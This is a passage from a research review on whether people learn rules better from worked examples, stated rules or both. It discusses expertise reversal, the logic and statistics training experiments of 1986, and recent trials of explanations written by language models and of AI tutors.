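*Expertise reversal* is a stronger version of this problem. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes it as what happens when a technique that reduces the load on beginners loses its value, or even does harm, with more knowledgeable learners. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues observed this change as they trained apprentices from manufacturing companies to program the controllers of relay circuits. Early in the training, apprentices who studied worked examples performed better than those who only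 solved problems. By the end, the problem-solving group performed better.

The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. People with little prior knowledge learned 0.505 standard deviations more with high support than with low support, while people with more knowledge learned 0.428 standard deviations less. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

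If a trial recruited equal numbers of people with low and high prior knowledge, and the support had these effects, the average effect would be about 0.04. Researchers would almost always report this as "no observable effect", even though half the participants had gained a good deal and the other half had lost nearly as much. They could discover this only by measuring prior knowledge and analysing the groups separately, which was not possible in the main Island Game comparison, with its middling players.

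"Support" in the meta-analysis covers much more than explanations, so these figures do not estimate the effect of explanations alone. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations (2012)* reports a more direct test, with 93 students learning to analyse data. The researchers created "experts" by giving some students an introduction with extra examples and illustrations, then assigned students in both groups to study with or without explanations. Expertise reversal appeared on a transfer test but not on a test of what students remembered. The "experts" had only read a better introduction, so very little preparation may be enough to change the value of an explanation.

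Knowledgeable people might do worse with more help for at least two reasons. They may use up working memory comparing the explanation with a method they already have, or they may lose time they could have spent practising. The difference matters for a trial of a learned rule because making the explanation optional would save experts time if they skipped it, but those who start reading may still be confused by a rule that conflicts with their own.

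### Examples that give learners something to do

Some recent studies have tried to make students more active when they use worked examples, instead of adding more explanation. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (Tithi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of example with 155 computer science students who were learning to construct logical proofs. All the students solved some problems unaided. Between these problems, one group studied completed proofs with an explanation of every step, a second found and corrected mistakes in proofs, and a third filled in missing links with the help of hints.

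On the final problems, which offered no hints, the average scores were 67.8 for the group with completed proofs, 72.3 for the group that corrected mistakes and 72.4 for the group that filled in links. The scores combined speed, accuracy and proof length. Prior knowledge mattered here too. Students who started with low scores applied the rules more accurately after filling in links (78.7%, compared with 71.8% after studying completed proofs). Those who started with high scores were more accurate after correcting mistakes (82.6%, compared with 74.4%).

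Both active groups spent about 1.1 hours or more on the training problems, compared with 0.8 hours for the group that studied completed proofs, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. The published p-values are also too low. They match a calculation that treats each student's six test problems as independent results, even though a strong student is likely to do well on all six.

Explanations may be especially useful when an example contains a mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research (2025)* covers 177 results from 42 papers on such examples. In the meta-analysis, people learned more when they received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it than when they received neither. Without an explanation, the learner has to work out what is wrong with the answer. The Island Game boards that showed what went wrong after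 a bad move may have been especially useful too.

*AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps students to have a chatbot that can answer the questions a printed worked example leaves open. Nine classes, with 86 students in the main analysis, were randomly assigned to three kinds of material on Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge that produces it. Three classes used a worked example on paper-like pages with questions to think about. Three used a chatbot that presented the same solution and questions, discussed the students' answers and explained further on request. The other three used the lecture script. All students worked on the same problem and took a concept test before and after.

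| Material | Before | After | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with worked example | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Static worked example | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| Lecture script | 59% | 67% | 65% |

All three groups improved. The chatbot group improved most on the immediate test, but the differences between the groups' gains were not significant (p = 0.07). Only 57 of the 86 students took the test four weeks later. Among them, those who had used the static example did significantly better than those who had used the script, but the static group had also started with the highest average. The two groups with worked examples did not differ significantly.

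This is a fairly close test of what conversation adds, because both versions gave the same solution. But the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and with only three classes in each condition, one unusually good class could have changed the averages. The chatbot also ran on a small open model from 2025, so a stronger model might have explained better. When students could choose their own material in a later homework assignment, between 62% and 71% of each group used only the static example, and no more than 8% used only the chatbot.

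### Where worked examples stop helping

A worked example usually shows one way to reach the answer. But to solve 3(x + 1) = 15, you can either multiply out the bracket or divide both sides by 3, which is quicker. Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star showed seventh-grade students both solutions to problems like this. Students who compared the two side by side became better at solving equations, and more flexible in their methods, than students who saw the same solutions on separate pages. But in a later experiment, comparing methods harmed students who had not tried to use algebra on a test beforehand, to whom both methods were unfamiliar.

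An explanation of a machine-learned rule normally gives only the machine's method. This may be good for beginners. People who already have their own method might learn more from a comparison that shows when the machine's method is better, though the trials so far have not tested this.

Learners can also copy the surface of an example without understanding it. Suppose the next problem about the red and white balls says that you put the first ball back. The probability of red and then white is now 3/5 × 2/5, or 6/25. Someone who has learned to "take one away from the total in step 2" will still answer 3/10. To make this mistake less likely, Schworm and Renkl recommend using different objects in problems of the same type, so that learners notice what the problems have in common, and similar objects in problems of different types, so that learners can't choose a method by the objects alone. Richard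 Catrambone found that even a simple label for a group of steps can help, because it encourages people to work out what the steps are for.

Examples lose value as people gain skill. Atkinson and colleagues relate this to John Anderson's theory that people first solve problems by analogy with examples, then follow rules they can state, then act quickly without consulting the rules, and eventually remember many solutions outright. Examples help most at the beginning, but fast, automatic performance requires practice. Teachers can allow for this by *fading*, or leaving more steps out of successive examples until the learner is solving whole problems. In an experiment with geometry students, Salden and colleagues removed steps on a fixed schedule for some students and, for others, when a program estimated that the individual student had mastered them. The second group did better on a delayed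 test.

With enough practice, people may not need much guidance. Angela Brunstein and colleagues taught college students to solve algebra-like problems in an unfamiliar graphical form. Students given no instructions made the most mistakes at first, but by the end they were faster and more accurate than those given instructions or demonstrations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter as many problems, about half of the students without instructions felt lost and wanted to quit, and the rest did worse than those given direct instruction. The Island Game and fruit trials allowed very little practice, so explanations might help people even less if they can practise for longer.

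## Can an abstract rule be taught by stating it, by examples, or only by both?

A worked example shows how a rule applies to one case but leaves learners to work out which details matter. Stating the rule identifies those details, though learners still have to find them in each new case. Two experiments published in 1986 separated these contributions by having different groups study a general rule of reasoning, examples, both or neither. Subtracting the examples-only score from the score with both gives the effect of adding an explanation, although the rules in these experiments came from logic and statistics, not from a machine.

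### Teaching the logic of "if"

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. You can see A, B, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that if one side shows an A, the other shows a 4? Most people choose the A, and many add the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver tried to teach people the logic needed for this puzzle. Neilens (2005) describes the experiment in detail in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*. The rule lesson was a seven-page booklet explaining that "if p then q" means the same as "if not q then not p" and warning against two common fallacies, one of which is concluding p from q. The examples lesson had two puzzles with realistic content. In one, a shop required a section manager to approve any cheque for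 $30 or more. People who received both lessons read explanations of the puzzle answers in the booklet's terms.

Everyone then solved new puzzles of the same form. The table gives the percentage of errors, with the cards named as in the A and 4 puzzle.

| Training | Missed the A | Missed the 7 | Wrongly chose the 4 | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 51 | 44 | 75 |
| Rule only | 14 | 48 | 33 | 65 |
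| Examples only | 10 | 45 | 37 | 62 |
| Rule and examples | 5 | 27 | 28 | 39 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that neither the rule nor the examples worked alone. Teaching the rule cut the error rate by 10 points and teaching the examples cut it by 13, but teaching both cut it by 36, well over the sum of the two. The explanatory effect was 23 points (62 minus 39).

People who had only read the booklet were less likely to choose the 4, so they had apparently understood the warning about concluding p from q. But they missed the 7 almost as often as people with no training. To choose it, they had to see that the 7 was a case of "not q". Only the combined lesson showed how the booklet's terms matched the details of a puzzle, and Cheng and colleagues believed this was why it worked.

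*Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that adults spontaneously thought of examples when they reasoned about algebra, and that training designed to give them more examples improved their conditional reasoning. For instance, if x is greater than 3, then x² is greater than 9. Someone who thinks of −4 can see that x² being greater than 9 doesn't mean x is greater than 3, even without knowing the name of the fallacy.

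### Teaching the law of large numbers

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught 347 adults and high school students that larger random samples usually give better estimates of a population. In one test problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day, losing on the left one and winning on the right one. An old man who has played them for years says the right one is fixed so that players lose much more often than they win. Keith decides the old man is wrong. A good answer is that Keith has seen only a few results, while the old man has seen many.

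The rule group read four pages about samples and populations, then watched the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. The examples group read three everyday problems with answers that applied the law. A third group received both lessons. There were also two comparison groups. One had no training, and the other read only a one-sentence statement of the law and a brief example about opinion polls.

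The researchers graded written answers to 15 problems on whether each used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea correctly. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all answers that used a statistical idea correctly.

| Training | Used a statistical idea | Used it correctly, if at all | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One sentence | 44% | 58% | 25% |
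| Rule only | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples only | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

Here the rule and the examples each helped on their own, and together they produced nearly the sum of their separate gains. Explaining the rule raised the use of statistical ideas by about 11 points, a highly significant difference, and good answers by about 10. Among answers that used a statistical idea, it was less certain that adding the rule to the examples improved quality (p < 0.10).

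The single sentence stated the law correctly but made almost no difference. The four pages and the urn must have added something, but the urn was itself a vivid example, so the "rule only" group had not learned from a bare statement. The "examples only" group had also read the one-sentence version of the law. The experiment therefore compared two mixtures of rule and example in different proportions, and the 11 points measure the value of a much fuller explanation, not of stating the rule at all.

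All three examples concerned objectively measurable outcomes, such as sports results. People who studied them improved as much on problems about lotteries and personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college, as on problems like the examples. Fong and colleagues took this as evidence that participants had learned something more general than how to handle one kind of problem.

### Why did the two rules behave differently?

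The two research teams, which both included Nisbett, gave much the same answer. People already have a rough version of the law of large numbers. They know, for example, that one bad day does not show that a footballer is bad, so a lesson on samples refines an idea they can already use. They have no similar intuition about the "if" of formal logic, so the booklet had nothing to build on, and people who saw only examples did not grasp the principle behind them.

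The scores before training fit this account. Without any lesson, people used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers about samples. Before training, students in an experiment by Neilens solved only about one in ten card puzzles with arbitrary content.

People do much better when the puzzle is about permission. When told that customers who drink alcohol must be over 21, they check the person with a beer and the person who looks under 18, the equivalents of the A and the 7. Cheng and colleagues argued that people reason about such cases with *pragmatic reasoning schemas*, sets of rules learned from experience with permissions and obligations. If so, stating one of these rules should help by itself. They tested this with a two-page account of obligations, including the rule that if the required action has not been taken, the situation that calls for it must not have arisen. The account improved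 performance on obligation puzzles more than an equally abstract lesson on checking whether one event implies another.

Neilens compared the two approaches directly, with 30 students in each group. She added two worked puzzles to the obligation lesson and replaced the realistic examples in the logic lesson with arbitrary ones. Her arbitrary test puzzles paired unrelated words, such as "coffee" and "goldfish". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

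| Puzzles about | Obligation lesson | Logic lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 48 → 75 | 50 → 52 |
| Permissions | 65 → 80 | 60 → 58 |
| Arbitrary pairs | 7 → 21 | 13 → 39 |

The logic lesson raised scores only on puzzles that looked like its examples, even though the same logic solves all three kinds. Students who had learned the more general rule therefore applied it less widely than students who had learned about obligations applied theirs. Neilens suggests that the realistic examples in the original logic lesson may have allowed people to use it on realistic puzzles. Both groups improved on arbitrary puzzles, but she had no untrained group, so practice may account for some of that improvement.

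Scoring may also explain part of the contrast between the 1986 experiments. A card puzzle counts as correct only if someone chooses exactly the right two cards, so a person who has learned half the lesson can still fail. But an answer about Keith counted as statistical if it mentioned chance, even vaguely. The law of large numbers is also simpler to apply, because you just look for the larger sample and trust it more, while the card puzzle requires you to consider each of four cards in turn. A fairer comparison would teach a familiar rule that takes many steps to apply and an unfamiliar rule that takes one.

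Most machine-learned rules are probably more like the logic of "if" than the law of large numbers, because a rule that people already half know is rarely worth explaining. The chemistry trial did use a rule people already knew, the grandparent rule, but the researchers had disguised it.

### When instructions and examples conflict

The experiments so far rely on people reading what they are given. In 1986, LeFevre and Dixon tested whether they do, in *Do Written Instructions Need Examples?*, by giving people written instructions for one way of solving a reasoning problem and an example of a different way. The procedure people used showed which they had followed.

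In six experiments, most people consistently followed the example and disregarded the instructions, whichever came first. When the researchers stressed that the instructions were very important, more people followed them, but the preference for the example remained. LeFevre and Dixon suggest that people may not fully process instructions because they believe examples are more useful.

This may be a sensible habit, because a reader can misunderstand an abstract instruction without noticing, whereas an example shows what somebody actually did. Instructions that agree with the example might still help people see which parts of it matter. But the result supports the suspicion that some people in the trials of learned rules skimmed the explanations and relied on the solved examples. Researchers could check this by including a few examples that are consistent with two procedures, only one of which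 fits the explanation.

### From examples to rules, with practice

People who start from examples often arrive at a rule. *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) traced how this happens. Its 28 students first memorised eight facts, such as that people went skydiving at 5 p.m. on Saturday and at 4 p.m. on Monday. Each fact illustrated a hidden rule, which for skydiving was that the second session always came two days later and one hour earlier in the day. Over four days, the students saw one session time for each sport and had to work out the other.

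Students could solve a problem in four ways. They could recall the original fact and reason by analogy, or recall a rule in words ("two days later, one hour earlier"). After enough practice, they could apply the rule without putting it into words, or remember the answer to a problem that had come up before.

To distinguish a rule in words from a practised one, Anderson and colleagues had students practise most rules in one direction only, for instance from the first session to the second, before reversing them. A rule in words works equally well both ways, because you can add two days or subtract them. On the first day, most students already said they were using rules, and they were no better in the practised direction. By the last day, students were 0.39 seconds slower in the less practised direction on rules reversed only in the last two days, and their error rate was 2.8 percentage points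 higher. There was practically no difference for rules they had practised both ways since the first two days.

In a second experiment, 22 students practised for five days, with some problems repeated often. The same one-way advantage appeared. Students also answered repeated problems slightly faster than new ones (7.74 versus 8.01 seconds), which suggests that they sometimes recalled the answer. Students' reports of their own methods were less reliable. One said they had used examples every time and another said never, which the researchers found implausible.

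This sequence limits what stating a rule can achieve. Stating a rule can let people skip the analogy stage, but in this task they got past that stage quickly on their own, from a single example of each rule. They still need practice to apply a rule quickly, and practice in one direction may not prepare them for another. For example, someone who has practised making two pairs in noughts and crosses may still be slow to notice that the opponent is about to do so.

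Working out a rule can also teach people something that hearing it does not. Lee and Anderson describe a 1967 experiment by Guthrie in which students learned to decipher coded messages. Students who had to discover the rules did better than students who were told them when later messages needed new rules. McDaniel and Schlager found in 1990 that discovery helped when students had to devise a new strategy, but not when they could apply the one they had learned. An explanatory effect usually concerns new problems that the same rule solves, so it would not reflect this disadvantage of explaining.

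### How concrete should an example be?

People may learn to apply a rule to new cases better from abstract examples than from familiar ones. For *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math* (2008), Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler taught undergraduates a mathematical system with three elements, which behaves like adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 3. Some students learned it with meaningless symbols, and others with familiar things such as partly filled measuring cups. Those who had learned with symbols were better at applying the system to an unfamiliar game.

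Kaminski and colleagues argued that familiar details distract learners from the structure. But the new game used arbitrary objects, so it resembled the symbols more than the cups. In 2011 De Bock and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a test with familiar content. Students who had learned with symbols again did better on the unfamiliar game, but students who had learned with familiar things did better on the familiar test. The advantage seems to depend on how closely the examples resemble the later problems, as Neilens also found with her arbitrary card puzzles.

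In *The Power of Examples* (2015), Rawson, Thomas and Jacoby tested what examples add to a definition. Students read definitions of psychological concepts, then either studied examples of each concept or spent the time restudying the definitions. The students who had seen examples were considerably better at identifying which concept a new situation illustrated. Micallef and Newton later replicated this benefit, and Zamary and Rawson found that students learned more from examples they were given than from examples they made up.

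These comparisons show that people learn less from rereading a rule than from seeing it applied. They do not measure the effect of explanations, because they add examples rather than explanations to a definition.

### Looking for a rule that has exceptions

The habit of looking for a general rule can do harm. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) showed this with two experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories. A broad pattern fitted every item in some versions but had exceptions in others, where people could get everything right only by learning about individual items. The researchers asked some people to explain why each item belonged to its category.

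When the pattern had exceptions, people who explained learned more slowly and made more mistakes than people who studied in other ways. They kept trying to apply the pattern where it failed. Williams and colleagues argue that explaining usually helps for the same reason, because it leads people to look for a broad pattern, which is useful whenever there is one to find.

The harm here came from explanations that people produced themselves, but a supplied rule that is only usually right could mislead them in a similar way. Many machine-learned rules are like this outside games with exact solutions. Learners who have seen only cases that fit the rule have no reason to suspect exceptions, so the examples given with it should include some that don't fit.

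### What a learner needs besides the rule

To use the noughts and crosses rule about making two pairs, players have to recognise a position where it applies, see which marks form a pair, and count the pairs for both sides after each move they are considering. They could recite the rule perfectly and still fail at any of these steps.

With the law of large numbers, the main obstacle seems to be recognising that the rule applies. Averaged over all the groups, people in the experiment by Fong and colleagues used statistical ideas in 75% of their answers about obviously random events, 48% of those about objective matters such as sport, and 33% of those about personal impressions. When they did use a statistical idea, they used it about equally well in all three, with 63%, 53% and 55% of such answers correct, and the differences between these last figures were not significant. The American Academy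 of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* gives an example in which it is easy to miss that the rule applies. Catherine has a truly excellent meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when she returns. The meal after an exceptional one will usually be worse even if nothing in the kitchen has changed, but most people would look for a change there to explain it.

The experiment made it easier than in ordinary life to recognize when the law applied, because the trained groups had read that it would help with many of the problems. But in another experiment in the same paper, formal training in statistics still helped people tested completely outside the course setting.

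Learners also have to recognise when a rule does not apply. Neilens taught some people the law of large numbers, then asked them to evaluate studies whose samples were large enough but which had other flaws. Nearly 11% of their answers wrongly criticised the sample size, and 60% of trained participants made this mistake at least once, while nobody in the untrained group did. The form of the question also affected whether trained people applied the law. In written comments, they criticised small samples equally whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. But when they gave the same arguments a quick rating for strength on a scale, they still favoured the conclusions they believed.

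The main difficulty with the logic booklet was matching a rule's terms to a case, and the combined lesson overcame it by explaining real puzzles in the booklet's own words. This suggests that labeling the parts of each example with the rule's terms is a simple way to present a learned rule. The Island Game did something similar by putting related territories in bold, which showed players where the pairs were.

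People need practice to carry out the steps, and without it the benefit of even a successful explanation may fade. Lee and Anderson describe a study in which Dean and Kuhn taught fourth-grade children to design fair experiments by changing one factor at a time. Some children had a single session of instruction, some had 12 sessions of practice with a computer program, and some had both. Instruction helped at first, but by the tests after the eleventh week, children who had only instruction had lost their advantage, while those who had only practised had kept improving. The chemistry, Island Game and fruit trials all tested people soon after the explanation, so any benefit they found might not have lasted.

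## Do explanations written by language models do better?

For the Island Game and fruit trials, researchers wrote sentence templates by hand, and a program filled in the details of each move or comparison. Every new task needed new templates. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can put a learned rule into words for any task in seconds. Ai and colleagues tested whether people learn from these explanations in a trial published in 2025 and revised in 2026. On average, people who read the explanations did no better than people who studied examples alone.

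### Choosing the most informative test

Participants in the trial were taught a strategy for finding the one faulty gate in a circuit whose lightbulb won't light. You test a point in the circuit by supplying power there. If the bulb lights, the fault is before that point, and if it stays dark, the fault is after it.

Suppose there are eight gates in a row, each equally likely to be faulty. A test in the middle leaves four suspects, whatever the result. A test after the first gate leaves one suspect if you are lucky and seven if you aren't. In bits, the information you can expect from a test is

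gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of suspects on one side of the test point. The 4/4 split gives 1 bit, which is the most any test with two outcomes can give. The 1/7 split gives only 0.54. If you halve the suspects every time, you find the fault in three tests. Working along the row one gate at a time takes 4.4 tests on average and can take seven.

It is harder to see where a test divides a circuit when the circuit has branches. Under the learned rule, a gate is "before" the test point only if all its outgoing cables eventually lead there. Hopper, an inductive logic programming system, learned the strategy in five stages, starting with recognising these gates and ending with picking the test that splits the gates most evenly.

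### How the models wrote the explanations

Two small coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder2, first described the learned programs in plain English. A larger model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then turned the descriptions into lessons. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini graded the resulting texts from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the top-scoring quarter by hand and chose one text for each of three lessons. DeepSeek R1 had written the first two and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the third. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones are far more capable, so the trial doesn't show how well today's best models would do.

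The third text takes about 320 words to explain that you should choose the test with the most even split. The researchers' own version, which they gave the judges for reference, takes 38. Many of the extra words introduce and apply a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". This is partly because the researchers had told the models to make up a name for each concept and to avoid analogies.

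The second text also seems to contain a mistake. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and you test the point just after gate 1. The researchers' reference answer puts gate 1 in one group and gates 2 and 3 in the other. But the model's text groups gates by whether they get all their power from the test point. None of the three does, so a reader who follows the text literally would put all three in the same group. The first lesson had used "exclusive" differently, for a gate that powers one bulb and no other. Ai and colleagues judged that the second text described the strategy correctly. If it didn't, some readers may have failed to benefit because the text was wrong, regardless of its length.

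### No effect in the planned analysis

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. The two groups that read explanations also saw highlighting in the pictures, but the examples-only group did not.

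Everyone then answered 15 questions. The first five were about circuits, five were about finding a clog in water pipes by measuring pressure, and five were about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works in all three domains, so the pipe and list questions tested transfer. Participants only had to pick the best first test for each question. The best available choice scored 1 and a useless one scored 0. Choosing a 1/7 split when a 4/4 split was available would score 0.54.

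The preregistered main analysis showed no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). This null result applies to the experts' explanations as well as the models'.

This trial would probably have missed a typical benefit from explanations. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, an ordinary statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, but adding instructional explanations to worked examples has an average effect of only 0.16. The examples-only group had also seen the strategy used, because in the third lesson everyone compared two ways of searching the same circuit and had to say which was better for finding faults quickly.

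### The people who started well

Ai and colleagues then divided participants by their score on the first trial question, with 56 people in the upper group and 88 in the lower. In the upper group, people who had read the experts' explanations did much better on circuits than people who had seen only examples (d = 1.08, where d is the gap in standard deviations; p = 0.046). They also did better than people who had read the model-written explanations (d = 0.97, p = 0.038). The model-written explanations made no significant difference compared with examples alone (p = 0.75).

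The two groups given different kinds of explanation saw the same highlighting, so only the text differed. But the study split 56 people into three groups, an average of fewer than 20 per group. If the two groups in the first comparison had about 16 members each, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8.

Ai and colleagues also divided participants by reading time. On lists, the experts' explanations helped good starters who read for longer. On water pipes, they helped good starters who read quickly, and only on the harder questions. There is no obvious reason why longer reading would matter in one domain and quicker reading in the other. Researchers who divide participants in enough ways will eventually find a group in which something seems to work. Ai and colleagues corrected their p-values for the number of comparisons within an analysis, but that doesn't account for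 their freedom to choose how to divide people. They describe these findings as exploratory.

The split into upper and lower groups is also a problem because it was based on the first trial, and a single question is a crude measure of ability. The paper uses "trial items" for the questions that came after the lessons. If the first trial was one of these, people had already read the explanations, which may have affected who counted as a good starter, though the three conditions were spread fairly evenly across the two groups.

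The result is also hard to reconcile with expertise reversal, which implies that explanations should help weaker starters most. The two could be compatible if a good first answer reflects how quickly people adapt to a new task, as the researchers assume, rather than how much they already know about circuits. Even a short explanation doesn't help someone who hasn't understood the task. Testing this would require a new trial that measures ability before the lessons and specifies the subgroup in advance.

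### What the model judges rewarded

The model judges' scores did not predict these results. The judges scored model-written explanations higher than the hand-written templates from the Island Game and fruit trials, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. But the one explanation that had seemed to improve people's play included the template for winning in two moves, which states little more than that you have two pairs and your opponent has none.

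The judges' instructions encouraged this preference. They listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the things to consider, but not how much a beginner can take in. The templates were also meant to accompany pictures of the board, so they look bare as text. A judge with different instructions might have preferred the templates.

The judges made large errors even though they had a correct answer for comparison. The method in one explanation by DeepSeek R1 was to count the gates before and after each test point along a single path, which gives the wrong groups in many branched circuits. DeepSeek R1 still gave this explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6 and o3-mini gave it 9.

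Other researchers have had similar trouble with model judges. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), which compared AI systems that design learning activities, lists a preference for longer outputs among the judges' known biases. Its own model judge gave many systems nearly full marks and was less discerning than expert teachers.

Even when a model's ratings of explanations agree with people's, the explanations may not teach well. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants on a Java course rated 200 tutoring replies that a model had also rated. They were stricter or more lenient than the model but broadly agreed with its ranking. The ratings didn't measure whether students learned from the replies, so the assistants and the model could have made the same mistakes about what teaches well. People can also prefer longer explanations as much as models do. In *Evaluation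 of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), participants strongly favoured a model's longer explanations of students' progress over a teacher's.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Learners may be no better than judges at telling whether an explanation worked, because they often think they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which people rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower.

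The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that people may judge fairly well whether they can follow a learned rule, such as "choose the most even split", but overestimate how well they understand why it works.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a machine's predictions. Their 107 online participants saw loan applications, each with a program's prediction of the risk of default, and tried to work out how the program made its predictions. They rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average, and at 4.75 after seeing how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the prediction.

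On a test of eight questions about what the program would predict, participants got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Taking the test did not lower their confidence. The average rating fell only after they saw their results, to 3.64, which was lower than before they had seen any explanations. Because everyone received explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations improved test scores. It does show that a rating collected right after an explanation can be much higher than the same person's rating a few minutes later.

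Chatbots can produce the same mismatch between how well people think they understand and how much they learn. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions designed to make students think harder. Students who used the standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most.

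The explanations people rate highest are sometimes also the ones they perform best with. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test while seeing an AI system's predicted answer. They rated model-written explanations best for clarity and understanding, and those who saw them also got the most answers right (72.5%, compared with 55.5% for those who saw expert explanations and 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction). But the explanations were for the questions people were answering, and nobody had to answer new questions without help.

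*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that an AI's answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing when it was wrong. It also found that the explanations people rated most helpful were ones a model had written after the answer, independently of how the AI had reached it.

### Can models stand in for learners?

Researchers can have a model study an explanation and take the test, instead of asking it to rate the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried this with 14 models in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. One of their tasks was based on a study in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. People scored 63.6% after explanations of what would have changed the answer, 61.4% after explanations of what had caused it, and 59.0% with no explanation.

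The models probably already knew the formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers replaced it with an invented problem whose variables had meaningless names. Each model answered 300 questions with each type of explanation. For 13 of the 14 models, the ranking of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, and for eight of them the two rankings were identical.

Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. By chance alone, we would expect about seven of the 14 models to correlate positively and two or three to match exactly. The actual numbers are well above that, but the models' results are not independent, because many of the models come from the same companies and all of them saw the same invented problem.

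According to Kenny and colleagues, a model should rank explanations in the same order as people do if its scores are wrong by about the same amount for each explanation, even if that amount is large. People scored only 2.2 points higher after the first type of explanation than after the second. If a model scores 20 points higher than people after both types, the first type stays ahead. But if it scores 20 points higher after the first type and 23 points higher after the second, the order reverses. Simulated learners are therefore most useful for telling apart explanations with very different effects.

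Simulated learners may be least useful for studying the problem that the circuit trial raises. If an explanation fails because it overloads working memory, a language model may have no trouble with it, because the model can refer to the entire text while it answers. In the blood alcohol task, the explanations gave learners extra information, which can help a person and a model alike. A harder test would be to give simulated learners the circuit lessons and see whether they, too, do no better with 320 words of explanation than with none.

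Telling a model to act like a beginner doesn't reliably solve this. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic mistakes and learning patterns. *StudentSim* (2026) cites measurements showing that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how many problems they solve and what kinds of errors they make. In another study it reviews, teachers found simulated students too attentive. That is a serious flaw here, because one of the most likely reasons for an explanation to fail is that people skim it.

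### Newer trials of model-written help

More recent trials have mostly tested chatbots as tutors, and few come close to comparing a learned rule with examples alone. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a 2026 review, concludes that human studies show these tutors can improve learning, but that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that students have learned.

One large trial shows why learning has to be tested without the AI's help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which 452 beginning programmers at the Technical University of Munich did a 90-minute Java exercise with an AI tutor designed to guide them, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with neither. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI. On a supervised test afterwards, which everyone took without AI, neither had learned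 more than that group. The differences were −0.07 standard deviations for the tutor and −0.01 for ChatGPT.

The most encouraging result comes from Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, which is older than the models in the circuit trial, 320 tutoring conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics. It used the replies of novice and expert tutors to write a guide to how experts respond. About 450 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to new mistakes. All of them had seen the same three example replies by experts, and some had also read this guide or another one, so the difference between the groups is close to an explanatory effect.

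GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. On average, people who had seen only the examples scored 0.84 points below experts, and those who had read a framework that researchers developed from interviews with experts scored 0.43 below. Those who had read the model's guide scored about the same as experts and significantly better than the other two groups.

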